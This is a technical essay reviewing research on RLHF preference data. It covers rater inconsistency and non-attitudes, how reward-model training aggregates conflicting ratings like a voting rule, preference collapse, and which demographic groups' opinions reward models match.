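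All of this transfers discretion to AI graders rather than removing it, and their priorities can differ from raters'. GPT-4o ordered 35 percent of pairs of principles differently from the human ranking in Anthropic's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37 percent and DeepSeek-V3 53 percent. Buyl and colleagues found that these three models from competing companies had broadly similar priorities, with support for democracy, human rights and non-Western views near the top. The models date from 2024, and current graders may differ. But if graders resemble one another, replacing people with them would make models more alike, regardless of what their users want.

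Checkable tasks leave raters the least room, since a proof is correct whether or not anyone likes it, but developers still choose the tasks.

### Are developers the elite?

All this supports the view that developers, rather than any group of raters, are the counterpart of the affluent in Gilens's studies. Developers hire the raters, write their instructions, choose the prompts, sample the answers, discard ratings they consider poor and write the principles for AI graders. The available experiments suggest that these choices can matter more than who does the rating. OpenAI's reward models were about 3 percentage points less accurate at predicting the preferences of contractors whose ratings were not in the training data, while adding one sentence about how to generate answers raised success rates from about half to between 70 and 90 percent. These results measure different things, though,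 and OpenAI's raters were much alike, so a more varied group might have made a larger difference.

The main problem with the view is that a developer can control a model without having a preference about how it turns out. The lean that Zhang and colleagues found appears in models from many competing companies, so a deliberate decision by any one of them is unlikely to explain it. Developers don't always agree among themselves either. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time, about as often as the InstructGPT contractors did. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers deliberately let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

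Developers make the decisions, so they are more like a government, including the leaders who control its agenda, than like the affluent. People at the 90th income percentile are citizens whose wishes a government may or may not follow. Developers can choose to follow their raters, their paying customers or their own staff, so showing that they have the most control doesn't settle whose preferences they follow. Raters' influence still depends on choices the raters don't make. Anthropic's crowdworkers could choose the subject of a conversation and the better of two replies, but they couldn't propose a third reply if they disliked both.

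## Whether ratings record preferences

A group can influence a model through its preferences only if its members have preferences about the answers they rate. Most rating forms require raters to pick a reply or move a slider even when they have no preference, and training treats the result like any other choice.

Answers to opinion surveys may not record real opinions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave almost unrelated answers. They seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that ratings of AI models have this problem and two others.

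### Ratings without a settled preference

In the PRISM dataset, one person typed "Hello" and the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The same person scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 at different times. No plausible preference would produce all three scores, so Ghafouri and colleagues call them non-attitudes.

Other raters form a preference only when someone asks for it, using whatever seems important at that moment. One PRISM participant asked a model whether Kanye West was a good role model, and it declined to take a side. The participant scored that reply 87 one time and 54 another. The reply could look balanced or evasive, and the score probably depended on which thought came first. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. It partly reflects the rater's values, but it also depends on wording and layout, so whoever designs the form has some influence over it.

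Raters with firm preferences can also interpret the same question differently. When asked which reply is more helpful, one rater may look for information, another for emotional support and another for something to act on. *Hidden Consensus* gives the example of Malaysia's year of independence. Some people will answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia. Asking them again wouldn't reveal the misunderstanding, because each would give the same answer.

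### How often raters contradict themselves

The simplest test is to show raters the same pair of answers twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with ten people, who repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The figure was 74 percent when they had originally called one answer much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better.

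If every rater had a stable preference but recorded the wrong choice one time in five, the two sessions would agree 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Other explanations are possible, and ten people are too few to reliably estimate the error rate of raters in general.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters would notice if their choices were swapped. Fifty people compared AI answers and then explained each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to report 91 percent of the swaps. One person who had rejected an answer about Lucifer then praised it as "specific and accurate".

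This is weaker evidence about the ratings themselves, because participants chose before the swap and may have trusted what the page showed them. But it casts doubt on written explanations, a common quality check, because Wu's participants spent as long explaining choices they hadn't made as choices they had, and wrote about as much. For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked raters to justify 28 percent of their choices in writing, and removed more than 350 people who failed several quality or performance checks.

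Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), participants wrote their own prompts and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the same 150 prompts for harm, from 0 to 100. Because these prompts were users' requests, not models' answers, the *PluriHarms* results are only indirect evidence about reward models.

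Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which a participant scored identical replies to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as mistakes such as careless reading, and 1 as a real but unsettled opinion. These figures don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the analysis covered only inconsistent cases. Some participants may also have scored both replies at the same time rather than on separate occasions. After the opening turn, PRISM participants rated two replies from the same model together, and a model can produce the same short reply twice. Someone who saw two identical replies might have marked one down just to choose between them.

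PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so the researchers searched for related ones with software that compares meaning, and found seven pairs. Three of the pairs were the same request in different words, and in 17 percent of cases a rater's two scores for such a pair differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for help manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

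The overall rates are less reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues report inconsistency in 36 percent of PluriHarms pairs, but they count any difference of 15 points as inconsistent, even between prompts they considered unequally harmful. For PRISM, they report inconsistency in 20 percent of 683 pairs in one place and in 55 percent of 43,933 pairs in another. The larger set may include different replies to the same prompt, which raters have good reason to score differently.

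### What a filter would remove

Developers could discard ratings from inconsistent people. Ghafouri and colleagues report that doing so in PluriHarms reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts and moves the average score by more than 13 points out of 100.

The details in their appendix suggest a smaller effect. The researchers split raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half, whose average scores differed by 13.2 points. Because the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one moves the overall average by only half that, about 6.6 points. For the verdicts, they repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Keeping only the more consistent half changed 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11 percent. Keeping only the less consistent half changed 11 verdicts. The reported 18.6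 percent appears to be the sum of the two, although no developer would apply both filters. Ghafouri and colleagues give no figure for removing half the raters at random, which could also change some close verdicts.

Their measure of inconsistency is also open to question. For each rater and each type of harm, it is

variance of the rater's scores for that type / variance expected if the rater's prompts were grouped at random

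An inconsistency ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores for one type of prompt, such as privacy, vary as much as their scores for unrelated prompts. But prompts of the same type can differ greatly in severity. On average, raters gave 28 to a question about how a school records grades and 51 to one about pupils' personal details. Ghafouri and colleagues expected the second prompt to score higher, yet a rater who makes such distinctions gets a higher ratio. Someone who scores every privacy prompt 90 gets a ratio of zero for privacy. The ratio therefore doesn't distinguish careless raters from discerning ones.

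Whatever the ratio measures, it correlates with a rater's average harm score at −0.65, so a filter based on it would mostly remove permissive raters and make the pooled verdicts stricter.

It is less clear that filtering would reduce any demographic group's influence. Li and colleagues found that men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower harm scores, so a filter against permissive raters might remove more of them, but personal traits explained only about 2 percent of the variation in scores. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether traits predicted inconsistency in 97 of the raters and found no clear relation with ethnicity, age, education, income, politics or religion. Women had slightly higher ratios than men, though the difference could be chance. A developer could therefore check that a filter leaves the demographic mix unchanged and not notice that it has shifted influence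 from permissive people to strict ones.

### Why raters disagree with one another

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an early study of why raters disagree, examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, excluding cases where every preference was slight.

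Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of the answer pairs that raters disagreed on in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and identified likely causes, often more than one per pair. Length contributed to about 40 percent of the disagreements. For example, when asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. Formatting, unclear requests and taste in creative writing were also common causes. Factual errors and other faults in the answers contributed to 14 percent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not noise. However, standard reward models favored one answer about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed.

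Their examples make this plausible, but the disagreement rates alone don't establish it. Suppose four raters have identical preferences and each makes a random error one time in five, the rate that would explain the three-day retest. Their ratings would still be split on 59 percent of pairs. Even when one answer is obviously longer, a rater who chose it might not choose it again. Researchers need repeated ratings from the same people to separate preference from error.

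Raters may also find several answers acceptable and have little reason to prefer one. In *Hidden Consensus*, 20 Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts. Three people judged each prompt's three answers and could accept as many as they liked. On 79 percent of prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by a majority.

Participants accepted 65 percent of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would have had at least two majority winners. The study therefore doesn't show that people agreed on which answers were acceptable. But each person accepted nearly two of the three answers on average. A form that required a single winner would not have recorded this, so some of the preferences such forms record may be very slight.

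### The rater's momentary state

Raters' choices may also depend on how they feel while working. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under sustained strain might favor replies that offer immediate comfort and postpone practical advice. If many raters worked under the same stressful conditions, the model could learn this preference as if it were their usual one.

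The paper proposes a way to audit models for this effect but has no data showing that it occurs. The evidence of strain it cites comes mainly from content moderation, where workers review disturbing material. Its planned pilot would measure the emotional style of three versions of Tülu 3, but the paper acknowledges that this couldn't show whether raters' state caused any differences. A direct test would need developers' private records of what raters had seen and how their choices changed.

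Related work on sentiment labeling offers a little evidence. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labeled texts in successive batches. The average number of identical labels they gave in a row rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. The increase was clearest for two of them. Fatigue could explain this, but the task didn't involve choosing between model answers.

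If strain does make raters favor comforting replies, hiring more raters under the same conditions won't remove the effect. Suppose strained raters supply 20 percent of the ratings and are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose the comforting reply. Support for that reply rises by 3 points, however many raters there are. If one vendor's workers are under strain and all come from one country, a researcher could mistake the effect of their working conditions for a national preference.

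### What random error does to influence

Even purely random error can make a group look less influential than it is, an effect called attenuation. When a researcher regresses a model's behavior on one group's support, and errors in measuring that support are unrelated to anything else,

measured slope = true slope × variance of true support / (variance of true support + variance of error)

Suppose two groups have equal influence, with a true slope of 0.6, and each group's support varies across behaviors with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points for one group and 20 for the other, the measured slopes are 0.56 and 0.30. The second group seems to have about half as much influence, though the groups differ only in measurement error. As in the policy studies, correcting for this error requires estimating its size, and conclusions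 can depend on that estimate.

When a group's raters make mistakes in the training data, the group has less influence on the model. Suppose 50 raters want warm replies, 50 want brisk ones, and both groups feel equally strongly. If nobody makes a mistake, the two styles tie. If the raters who want brisk replies choose the warm one by mistake 20 percent of the time, warm replies win 60 of 100 choices and score 0.4 points higher. With equal starting probabilities and the penalty strength β at 0.1, the model would give warm replies about 98 percent of the time.

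Errors in scores on a scale average out over many raters when the errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low. If individual scores have an error of 20 points, the average of 1,000 has an error of about 0.6. Raters who share a workplace or instructions may make similar errors, which cancel less well. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that with a correlation of 0.1 within clusters of 200, 1,000 raters provide only as much information as 48 independent ones.

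When raters choose between two answers, adding more raters doesn't recover the true level of support, because someone who prefers A can err only by choosing B. If 90 percent prefer A and everyone errs 20 percent of the time, A wins about 74 percent of choices, however many people take part. A still ranks first, but its lead in reward falls by about half. The ranking is reliable only if error rates are similar across groups, as the example of the warm and brisk raters shows.

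Developers could easily miss the damage that wrongly recorded choices do to a reward model. Wu trained reward models on data with some of the choices randomly reversed. Reversing about 16 percent of the choices halved the average gap between a small model's scores for preferred and rejected answers, and reversing about 33 percent halved the gap in a larger model. But reversing 10 percent lowered accuracy at predicting choices by less than one percentage point.

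Asking raters to repeat a few comparisons would help reveal when ratings don't record preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that adding 500 repeats to a job of 10,000 ratings would add $250 to its $5,000 cost, and they recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. A developer that records who gave each rating could also compare error rates between groups. However, repeats can't detect raters who consistently answer a different question from the one asked.

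## How training combines conflicting ratings

The formula that developers fit to ratings works as a voting rule for their raters, though few developers choose one deliberately. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes training losses as implicit rules for combining preferences. When there are only two possible answers, the rule can be worked out by hand.

### Two answers and two groups

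Suppose two groups of raters compare answers X and Y. Group A supplies 70 percent of the comparisons and picks X 55 times in 100. Group B supplies the other 30 percent and picks X only 10 times in 100. If w is A's share of the comparisons, and p_A and p_B are the two groups' support for X, the pooled support for X is

p = w × p_A + (1 − w) × p_B = 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.415

The reward gap that best fits these choices is the logarithm of the pooled odds:

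r_X − r_Y = ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(0.415 / 0.585) = −0.34

If group A makes 70 of every 100 comparisons between responses X and Y, and group B makes the other 30, the response that the larger group prefers can still get the lower reward. For example, A might pick X 38.5 times and Y 31.5 times on average, while B picks X 3 times and Y 27 times. Y then gets the higher reward because it is picked 58.5 times in total and X only 41.5. If B's choices stayed the same, X would get the higher reward only if A picked it more than about 67% of the time.

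When a group's support for X rises slightly, the reward gap changes by

rise in support × group's share of comparisons × 1 / (p(1 − p))

The last factor is about 4.1 here for both groups, so the effect of a change in a group's support is proportional to that group's share of the comparisons. A 10-point rise in A's support moves the gap by about 0.29, and the same rise in B's support moves it by 0.12. B's preference still prevails because its members mostly agree, while A's are divided.

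The groups' counterfactual influence, as measured by the removal test, differs greatly from their shares. The table is for a starting model that gives X and Y equally often, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model.

| Ratings in the training data | Pooled support for X | Reward gap | Replies giving X, β = 1 | Replies giving X, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 41.5% | −0.34 | 41.5% | 3% |
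| Group A only | 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% |
| Group B only | 10% | −2.20 | 10% | under 0.1% |
| Both groups, if B were evenly split | 53.5% | 0.14 | 53.5% | 80% |

With β at 0.1, removing the smaller group raises X from 3 percent of replies to 88 percent, while removing the larger group, A, only lowers it to almost nothing. The smaller group, with 30 percent of the comparisons, therefore has far more influence on this question, though A could still impose X if all its members preferred it.

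### How optimization magnifies a lead

A one-sided minority can outweigh a divided majority at any penalty strength, because the reward model already scores Y above X. What happens to X after that depends on β. With equal starting odds,

odds of X in the model's replies = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

If β is 1, the model gives two competing answers in the same proportions as raters preferred them. If β is 0.1, training raises the odds of one answer over the other to the tenth power, so an answer that won just over two-fifths of the comparisons almost disappears.

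| Pooled support for an answer | Replies giving it, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Raters therefore have the most influence over a model's behavior when they are almost evenly split between two answers. When β is 0.1 and the split is even, one more percentage point of pooled support for an answer raises its share of the model's replies by about 10 points. The same increase adds about 1 point when support is at 41.5 percent, and almost nothing when it is at 95 percent.

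In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which an answer with 51 percent support takes over completely. A perfect reward model would not prevent this, because it would record the split correctly but the minority preference would still be lost in the training that follows. Raising β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model, doesn't solve the problem either, because it preserves that model's tendencies.

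Their remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for variety, measured by the entropy of the model's replies. The exact solution makes each answer's probability proportional to exp(reward), which for two answers matches the raters' split regardless of the starting model. They tested a version of this on two small language models. The distance between the model's proportions and the reward model's fell by 41 percent for OPT-1.3B and 29 percent for Llama-2-7B, so much of the mismatch remained.

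The argument for training a model to match the split among raters is strongest where they differ in taste or values. It is weaker where some raters are mistaken. If 30 percent of them pick an answer without noticing its factual error, the model shouldn't repeat the error 30 percent of the time.

### Three or more answers

With more than two answers, a single score per answer may not fit the ratings for every pair. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard preference learning then ranks answers by their Borda count, which here is the average chance that an answer beats another answer in the set. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can give each answer any score.

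Training reaches its lowest loss when the reward model's predicted total wins for each answer equal that answer's total wins in the data. Answers with higher rewards have more predicted wins, so the answers that won most often must end up with the highest rewards. The totals match the data even if the prediction for each individual pair is wrong.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people and three colors. Three people rank blue first, red second and green third. The other two rank red first, green second and blue third. Each color gets one point for every color below it on each person's list:

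- Red gets 1 point from each of the three and 2 from each of the two, for a total of 7.
- Blue gets 2 points from each of the three and nothing from the others, for a total of 6.
- Green gets 1 point from each of the two, for a total of 2.

Red wins, although three of the five people prefer blue to every other color. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these preferences shows at which step blue loses.

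| Pair | Actual choices | Prediction from the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

Red's two win rates add up to 140 percent in both columns. A reward model that gives each color one score can match that total only by predicting the wrong winner between red and blue. Optimization then magnifies the error. If the model starts out equally likely to name each color and β is 0.1, it would answer "red" about 95 percent of the time after training.

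Maura-Rivero and colleagues confirmed the prediction on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, using 2,048 simulated comparisons. After RLHF, the model almost always answered "red". When they left green out of the data, the model almost always answered "blue".

Whether red is the wrong answer depends on what the ratings are for. All five people rank red first or second, while two rank blue last, so someone looking for a broadly acceptable answer might be satisfied with red. Green's role is harder to defend, because nobody ranks it first, yet its presence decides whether red or blue wins. If the list contained k near-copies of green, red would lead blue by 2k − 1 points. A language model that produces many versions of one unpopular answer could therefore change which of two popular answers wins.

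In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show that the same dependence affects DPO, even with unlimited data. To see how often it might matter, they estimated how strongly different groups of respondents favored each option in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option appears in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions, and the top option for 136. These figures are calculated from survey answers, not from tests of trained models, but they suggest that a developer's choice of answers to compare can determine which group's preference prevails on some questions, even if no one's preferences change.

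Real reward functions are also less flexible than the Borda theorem assumes. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) finds that linear reward functions, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its features, can violate majority preferences even when every pair appears equally often in the data. They can even rank one answer below another that every rater likes less, as a counterexample in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) shows. The same few weights score every answer, so changing them to fit some pairs better can reverse the ranking of another pair.

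### Why raters can gain by misreporting

The three people who prefer blue could get it by falsely claiming to like green better than red. Blue would still have 6 points, but green would have 5 and red only 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count is known to reward this kind of misreporting, and that standard preference learning therefore does too. A rater who wants one answer to win has a reason to vote against its strongest rival in every comparison, even when they think the other answer is worse.

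In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if three or more options can win, any rule that always picks a single winner from voters' rankings will sometimes reward a voter for misreporting their preferences, unless one voter dictates the result. When raters simply choose between two answers, nobody gains by picking the one they like less. But on a scale from 0 to 100, a rater who thinks an answer deserves 60 can raise its average more by giving it 100.

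A hired rater working alone has little chance of exploiting any of this, because each rater sees only some of the pairs, doesn't know the totals, and risks losing work if the ratings look odd. Users who organize online have a better chance, because they can agree on what to vote down and nobody pays them for accuracy. An and Du list resistance to strategic manipulation among the open problems for learned voting rules. Misreporting would also mislead anyone who used the ratings to study influence, since the people who prefer blue would appear to prefer green.

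### When majority rule returns

RLHF works well in practice even though it breaks many rules of good voting. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. In most datasets, only one person judges each pair of answers, so the winner receives 100 percent of the recorded choices for that pair. Xiao and colleagues prove that with such data, an answer that beats every other answer gets the highest reward.

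Developers who collect several judgments per pair can get the same result by keeping only the majority's choice. Training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat. In the color example, blue beats two colors, red beats one and green beats none, so blue wins.

But the theorem concerns majorities in the recorded data, which may not match the majority of raters when each pair is judged only once. Suppose a randomly chosen member of the five judges each pair of colors. Red has a 40 percent chance of beating both rivals, and blue has a 36 percent chance. In the remaining 24 percent of cases, each color beats one rival and loses to the other. A reward model also learns from many similar prompts. If thousands of nervous speakers ask for help and a different rater judges each pair of replies, the model in effect pools those judgments, which again reflect the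 split among raters.

Taking a majority vote before training also discards the size of each majority, so a 51–49 split affects the reward model as much as a unanimous choice, which favors majorities at the expense of minorities. Xiao and colleagues propose another standard, group preference matching, meant to make a model's mix of answers fair to subgroups, and prove that RLHF does not meet it.

### Strength of preference

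A choice between two answers shows which one a rater prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students about college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Trained on their ratings, the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This saves the majority a little reading, but poorer students may lose their chance to afford college.

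The Borda ranking would match the ranking by average benefit if every answer's benefit varied across people in the same random way. The Pell Grant breaks this condition because it matters enormously to some students and hardly at all to others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in such cases no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from anonymous comparisons. They add that giving more weight to intense preferences is also risky, because the people with the most extreme preferences may not be the ones a developer should cater to.

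Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average benefit a training method can lose. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer and assume that the user chooses between X and Y according to

chance of choosing X = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (u_X − u_Y)))

where u_X and u_Y are the utilities and s measures how reliably people pick the answer they prefer. They write this number as β, but it has nothing to do with the penalty. If s is 5, a user whose utilities are 1 and 0 picks the better answer 99.3 percent of the time. A method's distortion is then

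highest achievable average utility / average utility of the trained model

in the worst case over all populations of users. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method never loses anything.

To see why some loss is unavoidable, suppose s is 5 and about 4.8 percent of users give answer X a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The other 95.2 percent give X a utility of 0 and every other answer 0.02. The majority's preference is so weak that they choose almost at random, while the minority nearly always picks X. These effects cancel, so X wins half of its comparisons, just like every other answer. A method that uses only one anonymous comparison per person can't distinguish X from the other answers, even though X's average utility is 2.5 times as high as any other answer's.

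Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats in head-to-head comparisons. For large s, the bounds are approximately as follows.

| Method | Distortion with no penalty | Distortion when the model must stay near its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | between s and s²/4 | at least exponential in s |
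| Nash learning | s/2 | s/2 |
| Best possible guarantee from one comparison per user | s/2 | s/2 |

The exponential figure comes from a mismatch between the answers people compare and those the starting model usually gives. For example, most comparisons might involve an answer C that the starting model almost never gives. The fitted rewards for A and B then depend mainly on how each does against C, so they are a poor guide to whether people prefer A or B. Because the penalty prevents the trained model from switching to C, the model has to choose between A and B using those unreliable rewards, and it may pick the one that almost nobody benefits from.

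Gölz and colleagues do not establish how badly RLHF can perform when the compared answers come from the starting model itself, which is closer to common practice. The risk seems greater for developers who reuse public comparisons of other models' answers. All these figures describe worst cases, so they don't measure how much benefit an ordinary model loses.

Distortion can occur even when raters agree. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) assumes unlimited, error-free comparisons and a single shared standard of quality. The conflict in its analysis is between prompts. Suppose a model can't tell in advance which mathematics problems need double-checking. Double-checking makes most answers slightly worse, because they get longer, and a few answers much better. It therefore loses most comparisons, and training discourages it even if its average benefit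 is high. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any method that relies only on such comparisons, the worst-case loss grows at least with the square root of the number of strategies the model can choose from.

### What raters' identities would recover

Developers could recover some of what pooling loses by recording who gave each rating. Shirali and colleagues suppose raters belong to hidden types, each with its own reward function, and that the developer wants to train on the average of those functions. They prove that the developer can't determine even how answers rank by that average from anonymous comparisons. If the developer knows which pairs of ratings came from the same person, it can estimate how much the types disagree about each pair of answers and use that estimate to partly correct direct preference optimization (DPO).

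If every type judges every pair, keeping only the pairs on which all types agree can, in theory, recover the average of their rewards exactly. For example, if a rater from group A picks X with a probability of 55 percent and a rater from group B picks it with a probability of 10 percent, both pick X 5.5 percent of the time and both pick Y 40.5 percent of the time. The logarithm of 5.5/40.5 is −2.0, and half of that is −1.0. The groups' own reward gaps are 0.20 and −2.20, and their average is also −1.0. Pooling the two groups equally would give −0.73, which understates how strongly B prefers Y.

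The method works only if people within each type choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. In group B, a 90–10 split would have to mean that each member picks Y nine times in ten, not that one member in ten firmly prefers X. The method also discards the 54 percent of pairs on which the two raters disagree, and this share grows with more types. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any method of their kind that trains the language model directly and recovers the average must discard every disagreement. The practical alternative is to train a reward model for each type and average the scores, which takes more computation and requires knowing the types.

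The researchers tested the agreement method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The reward model's rankings matched the true average in 93.9 percent of test cases, compared with 89.6 percent for ordinary pooling. With DPO, the agreement method raised the figure from 67.4 to 71.7 percent. The researchers repeated each simulated judgment until the three types agreed, which would be impractical with paid human raters.

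### Which differences the reward model can see

A reward model can respond to a group's preference only if it can detect the difference the group cares about. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One part arises when the model internally represents different answers as the same, and the other when it distinguishes the answers but no set of scores fits the pooled preferences.

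The second problem is easiest to see in a cycle. Suppose two-thirds of raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two-thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 3 to 1. This can happen even if each rater has a consistent ranking. Each majority corresponds to a reward gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the gaps around the cycle should add up to 2.08. But if each answer has a single score, they must add up to zero. A representation that can't distinguish 1 from 3 hides the cycle, but it also hides the fact that two-thirds of raters prefer 3 to 1.

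In experiments on simulated data and on people's preferences about jokes and sushi, Dong and colleagues found that more detailed representations reduced the first kind of error and increased the second, with the total often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. More detail need not make the fit worse, although they describe this as a trade-off. Scores based on a detailed representation can leave the extra information unused and match those based on a coarse one, so the best possible fit is at least as good. In the cycle, both versions give all three answers the same reward and have the same total error. The extra error in the experiments presumably came from limits on the scores or from imperfect fitting.

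The result still matters for groups of raters. If a reward model can't distinguish a respectful form of address from a casual one, raters who care about the difference can't influence which one it rewards, however many comparisons they supply.

### Evidence from real reward models

Most of these theorems concern a single prompt and a fixed list of answers that people compare repeatedly. In the data used to train real reward models, the same pair seldom appears twice, and the models have to generalize from one prompt to another. Dai and Fleisig caution that differences between voting and RLHF affect what the classic voting theorems imply for models.

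Siththaranjan and colleagues tested what happens when a real dataset combines conflicting standards. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness ratings in Anthropic's 2022 data, one on the harmlessness ratings, and a third on both, without recording which standard applied to each comparison. They then had the reward models score replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help.

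| Training data | Scored the harmful reply higher | Picked the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness ratings | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Pooling the ratings produced a compromise that neither set of raters had asked for. On jailbreaks, the reward model often gave helpfulness more weight than harm, even though half of the comparisons rewarded avoiding harm. This result fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the reward model ranked replies by Borda count. The conflict came from the raters' instructions, not from differences between groups of people.

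The researchers also trained reward models that give each reply a range of scores instead of a single score. The range widened when the training data mixed the two standards. A developer could therefore detect some conflicts even in anonymous data.

Other evidence suggests that the simple formula understates the problem. It predicts smaller reward gaps on pairs that divide raters, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the gaps were nearly as large as on pairs where raters agreed. On divided pairs, the reward model had already exaggerated one side's lead before optimization magnified it.

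## Which groups' opinions models match

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers to opinion polls with those of 60 groups of Americans. The multiple-choice questions, a set called OpinionQA, came from Pew Research Center polls and covered topics from abortion to automation. The models' answers differed from the groups' about as much as Democrats' answers differ from Republicans' on climate change. The models reflected some groups' opinions poorly, including those of people aged 65 or over and widowed people.

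Santurkar and colleagues also found that models trained with human feedback were less representative than models trained without it. According to *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), they found that the opinions of OpenAI's tuned models were closer to those of groups resembling the people who had rated the answers. The raters may have steered the models this way, but OpenAI's instructions or example answers could have had the same effect.

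### Reward models and survey answers

Later studies applied the method to reward models, which are closer to the ratings. For a question with N ordered options, the usual measure is

closeness = 1 − distance between the two sets of answers / (N − 1)

The distance is the average number of steps along the scale that respondents would have to move to turn one set of answers into the other. A score of 1 means the two sets are identical.

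Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on 493 OpinionQA questions and on the PRISM dataset. Elle had each model score every option and converted the scores into percentages:

share of an option = exp(its reward) / sum of exp(reward) over all options

Closeness varied more between reward models than between groups. On PRISM, closeness to all participants combined ranged from 0.732 for one reward model to 0.930 for another. The PRISM figures use a different distance measure because its options have no order.

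The order of the groups was more stable. On OpinionQA, the reward models most closely matched the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. The average correlation between two reward models' rankings of groups was 0.67. It was 0.91 for income groups but 0.30 for ethnic groups. Prompting the reward models to answer as a member of a particular group made little difference.

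Elle concludes that reward models share social biases, but the measure could produce much of this pattern because it favors models that hardly distinguish between the options.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Closeness to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's answers | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | |
| Model that scores all options equally | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.83 |
| Model that strongly prefers the group's favorite | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 |

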